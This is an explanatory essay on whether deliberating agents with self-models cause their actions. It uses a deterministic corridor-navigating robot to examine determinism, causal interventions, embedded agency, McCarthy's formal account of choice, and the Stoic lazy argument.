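# Do agents that model themselves and deliberate really cause what they do?

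## What is being asked when we ask whether a decision causes anything?

A system deliberates when it represents several possible actions, evaluates their consequences and selects one on that basis. People do this when they pick a route to work, and engineers have built robots that do a simple version of it. Such systems often also have a self-model, a representation of themselves that may include their body, states, goals or future actions. Several fields ask whether deliberation causes the action that follows it. Philosophers of mind discuss this as the problem of mental causation, and writers on free will ask whether deliberation causes action in a deterministic world. Researchers in artificial intelligence face the question when they try to define what it means for a program to choose.

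If a person's decisions did not cause her behaviour, she would be little more than a spectator of her own body, and it would be hard to hold her responsible for anything it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) lists this among the reasons why the problem matters. On what the encyclopedia's *Agency* calls the standard theory of action, a movement is an intentional action only if the agent's own desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. The theory therefore implies that if these mental states never cause movements in that way, nobody has ever acted. Some philosophers instead hold that intentions explain actions without causing them, and others hold that the agent has a power to start things that cannot be explained in terms of her mental states.

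### A robot and its two siblings

The question is easier to examine in a machine than in a person. Suppose a robot can reach a room by either of two corridors. Corridor A takes 5 minutes when it is clear and 12 when it is blocked, while corridor B always takes 8. At the junction, a sensor detects whether A is clear. The robot then simulates itself going down each corridor, compares the arrival times and takes the quicker route, which is A when A is clear and B when A is blocked. The program contains no randomness, so the same sensor reading and stored map always produce the same route.

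Two other robots make the same moves as the deliberating robot. One uses a stored table with two entries, "clear: A" and "blocked: B", that its designers filled in. The other is wired to head for A and turn into B if its sensor detects an obstruction. Neither represents arrival times or compares anything, but someone watching all three move could not tell them apart. Then building work lengthens the trip through corridor B to 15 minutes, and a technician loads the new map. The deliberating robot now takes A even when it is blocked, because that route takes only 12 minutes. The other two still turn into B when A is blocked, and will do so until somebody rewrites the table or changes the wiring.

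*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) describes real robots that deliberate. Each of these machines, at the Bristol Robotics Lab, runs a "consequence engine", a simulator containing a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot and an exact copy of the robot's own controller. Every half second, the engine typically simulates 30 possible next actions, each for 10 seconds into the future. When two of these robots approached each other head-on, they passed smoothly four times out of five. The other time, both stepped the same way and got in each other's way, as people sometimes do on a pavement. Real motors and sensors are noisy, so no two runs are quite alike. The corridor robot has no noise, so nobody can claim that randomness accounts for its choosing.

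### The terms, applied to the robot

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws, fixes every later state. The state of the robot's circuits at nine o'clock does not fix its route on its own, because a porter may push a trolley into corridor A a minute later. The complete state also includes the porter, the trolley and anything else that could reach the junction in time. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century before the robot was built, together with the laws, fixed the route it takes on Tuesday. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from fatalism and predictability, which people often mistake for it. Fatalism holds that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, so a robot fated to take B would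 end up there whatever its simulations showed. Determinism does not imply this, since the laws may bring the robot to B by way of its simulations. Determinism does not imply predictability either, because a deterministic system can be so sensitive to small disturbances that no finite observer could forecast its behavior.

Supervenience relates levels of description, whereas determinism relates times. One level supervenes on another if nothing can differ at the higher level without some difference at the lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must match the original in its colours and shapes, though it will sell for less. Likewise, an electron-for-electron duplicate of the robot, in a matching building, would have reached the same decision. The reverse need not hold, because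 a few stray charges can differ without changing the decision. Supervenience is also a weaker thesis than it sounds, since even a dualist, who thinks that mind and body are distinct, can accept that the laws of nature forbid a mental difference without a physical one.

This slack between the levels is called multiple realisation, meaning that one higher-level state can be carried by many different physical states. The decision for A could sit in one memory chip or another, or in the relays of an older machine running the same program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam brought the idea to prominence in 1967 by arguing that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain although their brains are built differently. Some later writers doubt that brains supply many good examples. In one experiment, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, ferrets could see after researchers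 had redirected their optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. But they saw badly, and the rewired tissue had come to look like ordinary visual cortex, so it is unclear whether the same capacity was running on different material. This doubt has much less force for a robot, since software that runs on different hardware is the standard example of multiple realisation.

Physical closure is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The robot's wheels turn because a current reaches the motor, the current flows because a transistor has switched, and so on back to the light that entered the sensor. No step in this chain requires a nonphysical cause. Writers use the term "closure" differently. *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this principle "completeness" and uses "closure"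 for the stronger thesis that physical events have only physical causes. The weaker principle allows the decision to be a cause alongside the circuits, while the stronger one rules this out unless the decision is itself something physical.

A causal model is a set of variables with equations or arrows that say how each depends on the others. Five equations will do for the robot:

- Predicted time for A = 5 if the sensor reads "clear", 12 if it reads "blocked"
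- Predicted time for B = 8
- Decision = A if the predicted time for A is the smaller, otherwise B
- Route = Decision
- Lamp = Decision

The lamp is a small display on the robot's back that shows the letter of the chosen corridor. An intervention sets one variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing that variable's equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. Suppose A is clear and an engineer forces the decision to B. The predicted times stay at 5 and 8, because the intervention affects only variables downstream of the decision. The route changes to B, and the robot arrives three minutes later than it otherwise would have.

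Now suppose the engineer forces the lamp to show B instead. The robot still rolls down A. The lamp had always matched the route, but it does not steer the robot, just as a falling barometer accompanies a storm without producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the barometer example and requires an intervention to be "surgical", meaning that it may affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. An intervention does not have to be a human act or a free one, so a cosmic ray that flipped the right bit of memory would serve as well as the engineer. Causal models therefore go with the idea of a cause as a difference-maker, a factor whose presence brings the effect and whose absence removes it across relevantly similar circumstances.

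### Why the decision can seem idle, and three claims about it

By that test the robot's decision looks like a cause, but two arguments make it seem to do nothing. The first is about the past. If the state of the world long ago already fixed the route, the robot has nothing left to settle when it reaches the junction, and its simulations are a formality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a demon who has calculated someone's whole life in advance and watches it as one would watch a puppet unaware of its strings. The second argument is about the robot's physical parts. By physical closure, the charges in the circuits are enough to turn the wheels. The decision is present at the same moment and depends on those charges, so it is hard to see what it adds.

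These worries are independent, so answering one may not answer the other. If physics contained real chance, the distant past would no longer fix the route, but physical conditions would still fix how probable each movement was, and the circuits would still seem to produce the movements on their own. A soul that obeyed strict laws of its own would contribute something that circuits do not, but the distant past would still fix everything it contributed.

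The simulations can still cause the moves of the robot that runs them, even if a sibling with a two-entry table makes the same moves. Similarly, a lift carries its riders to the fourth floor even though the stairs also lead there.

People who argue about whether decisions cause actions tend to confuse three claims about what has no effect, and these claims need separate names.

The difference claim is that deliberation makes a difference to action. If the comparison had come out the other way, the robot would have gone the other way. Experiments can test this claim. Robohub's *Simulation based internal models for safer robots* describes a trial with real robots in a corridor, in which the "danger ratio" was about 20 per cent for a baseline robot that ran no simulations and zero for a robot that ran 8 to 10 at each time-step. The trial shows that simulating changed what the robot did, but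 not which step inside the consequence engine mattered, because it added or removed the whole engine.

The cause claim is that the decision, and not only the circuitry, is properly called the cause. Two people can agree about the result of every possible intervention on the robot and still disagree about whether the cause was the decision for A or the exact pattern of charge that carried it. The exclusion argument, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed most fully, is that the pattern of charge is the cause, because a sufficient physical cause leaves a distinct mental one with nothing to add. The answer depends largely on what one takes causation to be, since someone who thinks of causes as difference-makers will be readier to name the decision than someone who thinks of them as physical processes that push things along.

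The added-power claim is that the agent has causal power that its parts lack. This is trivially true of the parts taken one at a time, since the robot can reach the room and no single transistor can. The serious version is that the transistors, wires and wheels together, arranged as they are and obeying the laws they obey everywhere else, would not by themselves account for what the robot does. Emergentists hold a view of this kind about minds, and they generally reject physical closure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its survey of replies to the principle.

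One can accept the difference claim and deny the added-power claim. An engineer may be sure that every turn of the wheels follows from ordinary electronics, and she can still force the decision to B and watch the robot change corridors. The two are compatible because, given supervenience, she can alter the decision only by altering the circuits, and the altered circuits send the robot somewhere else. The success of physics in accounting for the parts is therefore good evidence against added power, but it is not evidence that deliberation makes no difference. Trials like the one in the corridor also do not support emergentism.

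### Agents inside the world they model

The engineer intervenes on the robot from outside, but the robot cannot step outside itself to do the same when it deliberates. It is an embedded agent, which means it is part of the world it reasons about and is made of the same stuff. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) introduces the idea with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. The game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, and choosing means finding the best input. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and she has no clearly defined inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her world, she can reason about herself and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind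 of parts as everything around her.

Most of the mathematics of rational choice describes Alexei. It looks for

arg max<sub>a</sub> f(a),

which is the action *a* with the highest score *f(a)*, as though the agent fed actions into the world from elsewhere. The purest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> so that simple explanations count for most, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Every world on its list is one that a computer could run. AIXI itself is not computable, so it could not exist in any of them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division between mind and matter, because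 it takes its own policy (its rule for turning observations into actions) to be safe from anything that happens in the environment. Its picture of the world has no room for a brick that lands on its processor.

Several theorists have tried to place such an agent inside the world it models. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace the environment with a "universe" that also contains the agent. Their agent predicts both its own actions and its observations, and starts out uncertain about both. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct approach, in which one universal predictor treats actions and observations as a single sequence. If an adversary picks the actions, the predictor can fail to learn a world that only repeats each action back. Rescaling its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment. It is not yet known whether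 the predictor without rescaling would fail when it picks its own actions.

The corridor robot falls between Alexei and Emmy. Like Emmy, it is fully embedded in the physical world. Its decision is a pattern of charge in a machine in a building, with causes before it and effects after it, so whether the decision moved the robot is an ordinary causal question, like whether a spark started a fire. But the robot's program treats the route as Alexei treats a button. It feeds "suppose A" and "suppose B" into the simulation as inputs, and the simulated building contains a body rolling down a corridor but no processor comparing 5 with 8.

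Suppose the technician loads a fuller map that includes the processor. What the robot will do at the junction is now what Demski and Garrabrant call "just another fact about the environment", and a good enough model would already contain it. The robot will take only one of the corridors, so one of its two suppositions contradicts the map it is using. This can lead to a bad decision. In the five-and-ten problem, a program that reasons about its own code in a natural-looking way takes a five-dollar bill when it could have had a ten.

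## How can a deterministic system choose, and is its choosing pointless?

The corridor robot compares two routes, although it will only ever take one of them. Many people see a contradiction here, because a machine whose next move is already determined seems to have no options to compare. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought the contradiction would disappear once somebody wrote down what such a machine computes. In a 1984 letter, *Free will and determinism*, he pointed out that designers must decide what attitude to give a robot about its own free will, since it has to apply the word "can" to itself. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) offered a short formal account, which he revised until 2005.

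### Several futures in the theory, one in the world

McCarthy used the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In this language, Result(e, s) stands for the situation that would follow if event e happened in situation s. Result does not specify which of the many events that could happen in s does happen, so the future branches, and McCarthy therefore calls the theory nondeterministic. Another expression, Occurs(e, s), states that e does happen in s, which makes Result(e, s) the next situation. Each such statement rules out the other branches from s, and once there is one for every situation, only one future remains.

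For an actor with two available actions, a1 and a2, two formulas do the work (slightly simplified here):

- Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), otherwise a2
- Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

The definition of Choose compares the ends of two branches. The Occurs formula then states that the actor does whatever Choose has picked.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John". In situation S0, John can do A1, which leads to S1, where he has $2 million, or A2, which leads to S2, where he has $1 million. He always prefers a situation in which he is richer. What he does then follows in a few steps:

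1. John is richer in S1 than in S2, so he prefers S1 to S2.
2. S1 is Result(A1, S0) and S2 is Result(A2, S0), so he prefers the result of A1 to the result of A2.
3. By the definition of Choose, Choose(John, A1, A2, S0) = A1.
4. By the Occurs formula, John does A1 in S0, and the next situation is S1.

For brevity, McCarthy left out the axioms stating that A1 and A2 are the only actions open to John. If he had a third, step 3 would not determine what he does.

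S2 never happens, but it is still true that A2 would have led to it, and the derivation needs that fact to show that the $2 million is the better outcome. The theory that the agent computes with contains several branches, although the world follows only one. For the corridor robot, Result(take A, junction) is an arrival after 5 minutes, or after 12 if a trolley is in the way, and Result(take B, junction) is an arrival after 8. McCarthy stresses that these computed results are "approximate situations", simple enough for a machine to handle, rather than complete states of the world. The robot is still choosing even if it gets one of them wrong.

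McCarthy wrote the link between John's choice and his action into the Occurs formula as an assumption, so the formulas do not prove that the choice causes the action. He did show that a deterministic process can run by comparing several futures without any inconsistency. If that link holds, the comparison affects the outcome, since a John who preferred poverty would have done A2.

McCarthy said that readers whose philosophy forbade calling this real free will could call it imitation free will. His account left out praise and blame, and it did not require the system to know that it was choosing. Chess programs qualify, and he thought that greedy John might be about the simplest system that does. He disagreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had argued that free will depends on complexity.

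### Same moves, different insides

The usual program for noughts and crosses compares possible moves. The game has so few positions, though, that a programmer could store the right move for each one in a table, and the resulting program would play exactly the same games. According to McCarthy, only the program that compares moves has free will in his sense, so whether a system chooses depends on its internal structure and not only on its behaviour. He pointed to a real case, Ken Thompson's programs for chess endings with five or fewer pieces, which looked up their moves instead of searching ahead. He thought that tables for more pieces were infeasible. They have since reached seven pieces, but a full game starts with 32.

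By this test, the corridor robot chooses and the other two robots do not. The one with the stored table works like Thompson's program, and the one wired to turn at an obstruction is closer to an animal with a blink reflex. McCarthy contrasts such a reflex with deciding whether to push through some bushes by weighing the advantages against the danger to one's eyes. Only the decision about the bushes is a choice. With practice, people often stop comparing consequences and respond automatically.

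A table that gets every case right still doesn't choose, because its entries record comparisons made earlier, somewhere else. The robot's designers noticed that 8 minutes is longer than 5 and shorter than 12, and Thompson's tables came from a program that worked backwards from finished games. The table stores only the outcomes, so the machine that reads it cannot make the comparisons again. That is why the sibling with the table took the slower route after corridor B was lengthened.

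Behaviour can still be evidence of structure. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off a shelf on that side. The prize then bounces off a series of six baffles and reaches either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. An ape that trained on 32 of them might have memorised the answers. If it then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was predicting the bounces. The new map tested the robots in the same way. McCarthy also imagined examining a frog's brain. He would give up his "prejudice" that frogs only react if the part of the brain that responds to the taste of a fly became active for each of two visible flies in turn, and the frog then picked consistently by taste.

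Three philosophers of physics have since arrived at a similar notion by another road. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set three conditions for agency. An agent must be able to build a model of the world that includes its own place in it, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. She puts the chance of rain at 0.8, the exercise at +5 and a soaking at −10. Walking is therefore worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it does not, which averages out at

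(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3,

and she should take the bus if it scores better than that. None of this requires determinism or rules it out. The modelling and the selection may include some randomness, as long as they are not entirely random.

Adlam and colleagues also discuss the lookup table, and they are less strict than McCarthy. They object that a table would not work in a complicated world, because it would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals, and could only interpolate when something new turned up. A system that chooses well across a wide range of circumstances must in effect represent facts, such as that rain makes walking worse. They allow that the difference between modelling and looking up is a matter of degree. The corridor robot is at the simple end, where a table with two entries is enough until the building changes.

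Their main result is an argument from physics that a purely quantum system could not deliberate. Deliberating takes one copy of the world-model for each option, and quantum theory forbids the perfect copying of an unknown quantum state. If they are right, comparing options is a physical process with physical requirements, which suggests that "deliberation" is more than a name for whatever a machine does before it acts.

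### What "could" means to a search

If the robot takes A whenever A is clear, did it ever really have B as an option? The computer scientist Gary Drescher built a lecture around this question, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). He imagined a virtual world in which an agent stands with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The world is a computer program, so its starting conditions and rules fix everything that happens. The agent works out that moving right would bring it fruit and that moving left would take it over the edge, and it moves right. It was never going to move left, partly because it worked out what would happen if it did.

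Drescher treats choice as a computation that selects an action according to how desirable things would be if the agent took it. Some people object that no choice occurs because the result was fixed in advance. He answers that, by the same reasoning, a computer never adds up a list of numbers, since the total was also fixed in advance.

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on artificial intelligence, asked where the feeling of having options comes from. He starts with a simple planning program that begins with the present state and collects the states it has found a way to reach. If there is a known route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, the program adds Berkeley to the collection. The basic actions have to count as reachable from the start, because otherwise the program would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky suggests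 that human brains run a planner of this general kind, and that "I could do that" is how the label "reachable" feels from inside.

On this account, "I could jump off that cliff" is short for "I could jump off that cliff if I wanted to". It can be true of someone whose brain works in such a way that she will never want to jump, which makes it physically impossible that she will. Yudkowsky distinguishes this "could" from the one in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a probability. He also explains that a deterministic chooser must consider options it will not take, because nothing in the program marks which option it will take until the comparison is finished. McCarthy and his colleague Patrick Hayes had earlier explained "can" in terms of a machine's place among the other machines it interacts with.

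This explains why a deterministic agent has to treat several actions as open. A philosopher who thinks free choice requires more than one physically possible future will accept the explanation and still deny that the agent has free choice. That disagreement is about what freedom requires and doesn't affect the description of the search.

### If it is fated, why bother?

A system might choose and yet be wasting its time. The ancient version of this worry is called the idle or lazy argument. Cicero, in *De Fato*, a work of 44 BC that H. Rackham translated in 1942, puts it in terms of a sick man wondering whether to send for a doctor:

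1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero remarks that anyone who accepted this argument would never do anything. He also notices that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". It can start instead from the claim that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity, and the rest follows as before.

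The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate governs everything, so he could not reject premise 3. He objected instead to the words "whether or not". He said that some facts are simple, so if Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, we cannot add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Similarly, Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Such outcomes are fated only together with what brings them about, or "condestinate" in Rackham's translation. A patient whom the doctor cures was fated to call the doctor as well as to recover.

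The wrestling example makes Chrysippus' reply look narrower than it is. Hildebrandt (2022) observes in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* that nobody can wrestle alone, but plenty of patients get better without a doctor. She concludes that Chrysippus must have meant all the causes that produce an outcome in a particular case, not only those without which it could never happen.

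The corridor robot shows the flaw in the lazy argument. When A is clear, determinism implies that the robot will arrive in 5 minutes. The lazy argument assumes that it would arrive in 5 minutes whatever it decided. That assumption is fatalism, and it is false here because forcing the decision to B would make the robot late. "Whether or not" is a claim about what would happen under an intervention, and determinism does not imply that claim.

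Alexander of Aphrodisias, a later follower of Aristotle, applied the argument to deliberation. He wrote that if prior causes settle everything, then after deliberating we must do what we would have done anyway, so we gain nothing from deliberating except having done it. That does not follow either. In the corridor trial that Robohub described, the robots that simulated ahead behaved more safely than the baseline that did not.

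Tad Brennan, a scholar of Stoicism, objects more persuasively on Alexander's side that deliberation makes no sense unless the deliberator can choose between at least two options. Hildebrandt replies for Chrysippus that two options are possible for the deliberator in the sense that nothing but her own nature prevents her from taking either. Chrysippus compared action to a stone cylinder rolling down a slope. Somebody has to push it, but it rolls because of its shape, and a square block might have stayed put after the same push. Likewise, the sight of a cake prompts a person to eat, and her character determines whether she does. The comparison does not resolve the harder question of whether it matters that she did not make her own character.

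In his most interesting version, Alexander drops the claim that effort is useless and asks which mistake would be safer. If determinism is true and people believe it is false, he says, they are wrong only in words, because they will do what they were always going to do. If it is false and they believe it is true, they may grow lazy and fail to do things they could have done. He concludes that it is safer not to believe in determinism. Hildebrandt thinks this argument is more successful than his others, although she doubts that many people would conclude from determinism that their actions make no difference.

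Wrongly rejecting determinism may not be as safe as Alexander's argument assumes. Beliefs have effects in a deterministic world too, so a false one can do damage. The Stoics, for instance, thought that people become happier by learning to desire only what in fact happens, and on their view someone who wrongly rejects determinism may miss out on that happiness. Even if Alexander is right about the risks, his argument gives a reason to avoid believing in determinism but doesn't show that deliberating in a deterministic world is pointless.

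Drescher sums up the reply to all such arguments as "inalterability does not imply futility". Nothing that will happen in his virtual world can be altered, including the agent's step towards the fruit. But an effort is futile only if things would have turned out the same without it, and if the agent had not compared its options, it might well have gone over the cliff. An agent that reasoned "nothing can change, so there is no point in doing anything in particular" would do worse than one that compared its options. Anyone designing agents to reach their goals would therefore build them to compare options, and natural selection would favour such agents too. Drescher goes on to defend a much more disputed claim, that it can make sense to act for the sake of things one's action does not cause.

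### "Me" against physics

The lazy argument has lasted despite plainly failing, and Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Physics* (2008) traces its appeal to a picture that people hold without noticing. In this picture, "Me" and "Physics" are rivals, each with a separate arrow to "Future". If physics then fixes the future completely, nothing remains for me to fix. The remedy is to put "Me" inside "Physics". Nobody asks whether a cup was picked up by a hand or by its fingers, thumb and palm, because people can see that these parts make up the hand. They cannot see atoms making up a decision, so physics and the person seem to be rivals.

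Yudkowsky goes further and argues that choice requires determinism, at least in places. A robot whose comparison had no reliable effect on its wheels would gain nothing by comparing. This is a good reason to want a reliable link between deciding and moving, but not to want the whole universe to be deterministic. The robot could still benefit from comparing if the porter's movements were slightly random.

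Treating the agent as part of physics refutes the idea that the laws of nature determine her actions without her playing any part. It is a weaker reply to someone who says that the circuits cause her actions and her decision causes nothing, because that critic already agrees that the decision is part of physics.

*Timeless Control* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, addresses the worry about the past by explaining that the state of the world at six in the morning leads to a light bulb's state at 7:02 through what happens at seven, including your choice. He suspects that people instead imagine a "Determinator", which at six writes down the choice you will make at seven and, separately, whether the bulb will be on at 7:02. In that picture, the choice and the outcome have a common cause, but the choice does not cause the outcome. Changing the choice would leave the bulb as it was, so the lazy argument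 would be sound, and the choice would have no more effect than the lamp on the corridor robot's back.

He adds that anyone who computes the future from the past must also compute something that looks exactly like the present in between. This is plausible for the complete future but too strong for a single fact about it. An onlooker with a two-line table can predict the corridor robot's route from the sensor reading without comparing 5 with 8. But the robot doesn't use her table, and it still gets to the corridor by making the comparison.

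Controlling the future means determining what it contains. Some people feel that they control nothing unless they can change the future, but Yudkowsky replies that nobody has ever changed a single moment. A bulb that is off at 7:00 and on at 7:02 has changed from one time to another. For the bulb's state at 7:02 to change, there would have to be a second kind of time for it to change in. We already accept that people can determine the past without being able to change it. If a woman rescued three toddlers from a burning orphanage an hour ago, nothing can alter that now, but nobody infers that her decision made no difference to the toddlers.

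### Is deciding only finding out?

In the forum post *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), the pseudonymous writer shminux draws a bleaker conclusion from the same physics. shminux argues that people are automata and that part of what they do is predict. When they predict their own behaviour, reaching the prediction feels like making a choice. They are like a passenger who turns a fake steering wheel while watching the landscape go by. On this view, deciding means discovering which of several possible worlds is the actual one, and doesn't change the world.

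This view is partly right, because deciding does involve learning. The dispute is over whether it involves anything more. Yudkowsky also says that an agent must at first not know what it will do, so every decision ends some ignorance. When the robot finishes its comparison, its memory contains new information about its route. The view also gives short answers to puzzles about agents whose behaviour somebody else can predict. One lists the possible worlds and notes what the agent gets in each, without asking what causes what.

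One commenter under the essay replied that real steering wheels exist and that real drivers steer with them. In this commenter's view, agency is a matter of control systems, which experiments can detect in living things and some machines and can show to be absent elsewhere. Such an experiment could be run on the corridor robot. If an engineer makes it register that A is blocked when A is clear, no trolley appears in the corridor, because the robot's information about the trolley does not produce the trolley. But if the engineer forces its decision to B, the robot goes down B. If the decision were only a discovery about the route, changing it would not change the route.

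Shminux answers that "what would have happened" exists only in an observer's model and corresponds to nothing in the physical world. That position is consistent, but it isn't specific to decisions, since someone who gives up all statements about what would have happened can no longer say that a spark caused a fire. The commenter objected that the same reasoning would rule out cars, atoms and jumbo jets, since they too are made of smaller things. Shminux accepted cars as useful models and agreed that it can be useful to model behaviour as a control system.

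Another commenter offered a way to have causes at two levels without any pushing from the top down. Let a function t give the next exact physical state after each state l. Let f(l) be the coarse description of l, and let T(h) be the set of coarse descriptions that may come after description h. The two levels fit together if, for every l,

f(t(l)) is in T(f(l)).

The robot's state "has decided on A" might lead to "rolling into A" or, if the battery is flat, to "standing still". The condition requires every exact pattern of charge that counts as having decided on A to develop into one of those two states. When this holds, each level has its own laws, and neither level interferes with the other.

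Shminux accepted this, comparing it to the way the laws of heat emerge from the motion of molecules, and conceded that a decision can cause change in the world in the same sense. Shminux still objected to any free choice that would let one exact physical state lead to several different outcomes. McCarthy, Drescher and Yudkowsky do not believe in that kind of choice either, so much of the disagreement is about the word "choice".

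The essay's advice creates more problems for its argument. Commenters asked how to list the possible worlds, including those where a person does something she will not actually do, and pointed out that nobody has a general formal procedure for this. Shminux replied that the method is descriptive, not prescriptive. Yet the essay recommends its outlook as a way to make better decisions, and acknowledges the irony. If reading it can lead someone to reason differently and therefore act differently, then her reasoning affects what she does.

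*Learning can be deciding*, another forum essay, argues the converse. In its example, a person wants to predict the temperature of a room in ten minutes, which depends on whether she opens the windows or turns on the air conditioning. She can forecast the weather outside without making any such decision, but she can't finish her forecast for the room until she has decided what to do.

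## How can a decision be located inside a causal model of the world?

McCarthy's formulas for greedy John assume that he does whatever he has chosen. To examine this link between choice and action, we need a description of the world in which the chooser is one part among others and we can cut its connections to the rest. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had worked one out decades earlier. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) treats the world as a system of interacting automata, simple machines that each have a state and send signals to one another. At each time step, an automaton's state determines the signals it sends, and its state and the signals reaching it determine its next state, so the whole system is deterministic.

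### Cutting the wires

To find out what one automaton can do, McCarthy and Hayes disconnect all the signal lines that leave it and replace them with free inputs. The automaton "can" bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those inputs would eventually bring it about, regardless of what the automaton would actually have sent.

Their example has three automata, which all start in state 0 and follow these rules:

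- Automaton 1 goes up by 1 at every step. It sends a 2 if its state is 0, and otherwise a 1.
- Automaton 2 goes up by the signal from automaton 1 plus twice the signal from automaton 3.
- Automaton 3 stays at 0 if it is at 0, and in that state it sends a 0.

At the first step automaton 1 sends a 2, so automaton 2 jumps from 0 to 2. Its state never goes down, so it will never be in state 1. If we cut the line from automaton 1 and send a 1 along it instead, automaton 2 moves to state 1, which means that automaton 1 can put it there. Automaton 3 can't, because the 2 from automaton 1 reaches automaton 2 whatever automaton 3 sends. When McCarthy (2000) returned to the example, he wrote that automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1 "but won't", which means that part of a deterministic system can do something it will never do.

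This cut is an early form of intervention. McCarthy and Hayes also concluded that an automaton caused a condition if changing its output would have prevented that condition.

The same operation works on the corridor robot. The graph of its causal model has arrows from both predicted times to the decision, and from the decision to the lamp and the route. We can add the trolley, with one arrow to the sensor and another to the arrival time, which also depends on the route. Cutting at the decision removes the two arrows that lead into it and keeps the two that lead out. So when A is clear, the robot can arrive in 8 minutes by taking B, although it won't. It can't arrive in 3 minutes, because neither setting of the decision produces that result.

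The robot with the stored table gives exactly the same answers, since a cut in the same place leaves the same arrows leading out. Even a robot with a dead processor "can" take B in this sense. Ability, on this definition, depends on an automaton's position in the system and not on its inner workings. McCarthy and Hayes admitted that this sounds wrong when the automaton is a person, and they suggested moving the cut further in:

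- If we cut at the joints, a man can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it.
- If we cut where the nerves meet the muscles, he can no longer do that, but he can ride a unicycle, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.
- If we imagine an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain and cut there, he can't dial the President's private number, because his brain doesn't contain it.

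They thought that no single cut is best, and that people sometimes use two in one sentence. McCarthy later distinguished what an agent can achieve, which depends on its position, from what it knows about what it can achieve, which depends on its internal structure. He remarked that East Germany deprived its citizens of choices, but not of any freedom that quantum mechanics might supply. Deliberation belongs with the agent's knowledge of its options. The cut alone can therefore establish that the robot's decision makes a difference, but not whether the robot deliberates or looks up the answer.

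### Are the laws of physics a rival cause?

Ordinarily, nobody cuts the arrows into the decision. They still connect it to the whole past, so it may seem that the past and the laws of physics are what really move the robot. The philosopher Ismael argues in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* that this view misunderstands both laws and causes.

The basic laws of Newtonian physics connect the complete state of a system at one time with its complete state at another, and later states fix earlier ones just as earlier states fix later ones. Nothing in the equations compels anything else to happen. Causal claims add information about what would happen if we separated one variable from its past and let it vary freely. Ismael imagines a newscast in which a weatherman forecasts rain and President Obama announces new measures in Afghanistan. Each broadcast is a good sign of what will follow, but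 firing Obama would prevent the measures, while firing the weatherman would not prevent the rain.

Her main example is a car engine. Suppose Joe, who wants to be a mechanic, has a rule for calculating the engine's complete state at any time from its state at any other. He could predict everything the engine will do if nobody touches it, but he couldn't work on it. To do that, he needs to know how the camshaft, the valves and the piston each respond when their inputs vary freely, including in ways that never occur while the engine holds them together. Parts put together in different ways could produce the same overall motion but respond differently when a mechanic changes something. A model of the whole engine therefore leaves out information that models of its parts contain, although the models don't contradict one another.

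Ismael treats decisions the same way. In a model that someone uses to decide what to do, her action is a free variable, while in a wider model of her upbringing or her brain, it is an effect. Ismael sees no more conflict between the two models than between close-up and distant views of a building. Which one to use depends on the purpose. On this view, the laws describe how the whole system develops, including the decision, so they are not an extra cause that pushes against it.

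Ismael's claim that the laws are silent about interventions is a little too strong. Someone who knew the exact physical state of the robot and its surroundings could alter the few charges that carry the decision, leave everything else alone and use the laws to calculate what happens next. But she could not work out from the laws which charges to alter or what to leave alone. Those choices define the causal question, and Ismael is right that they come from the person asking it.

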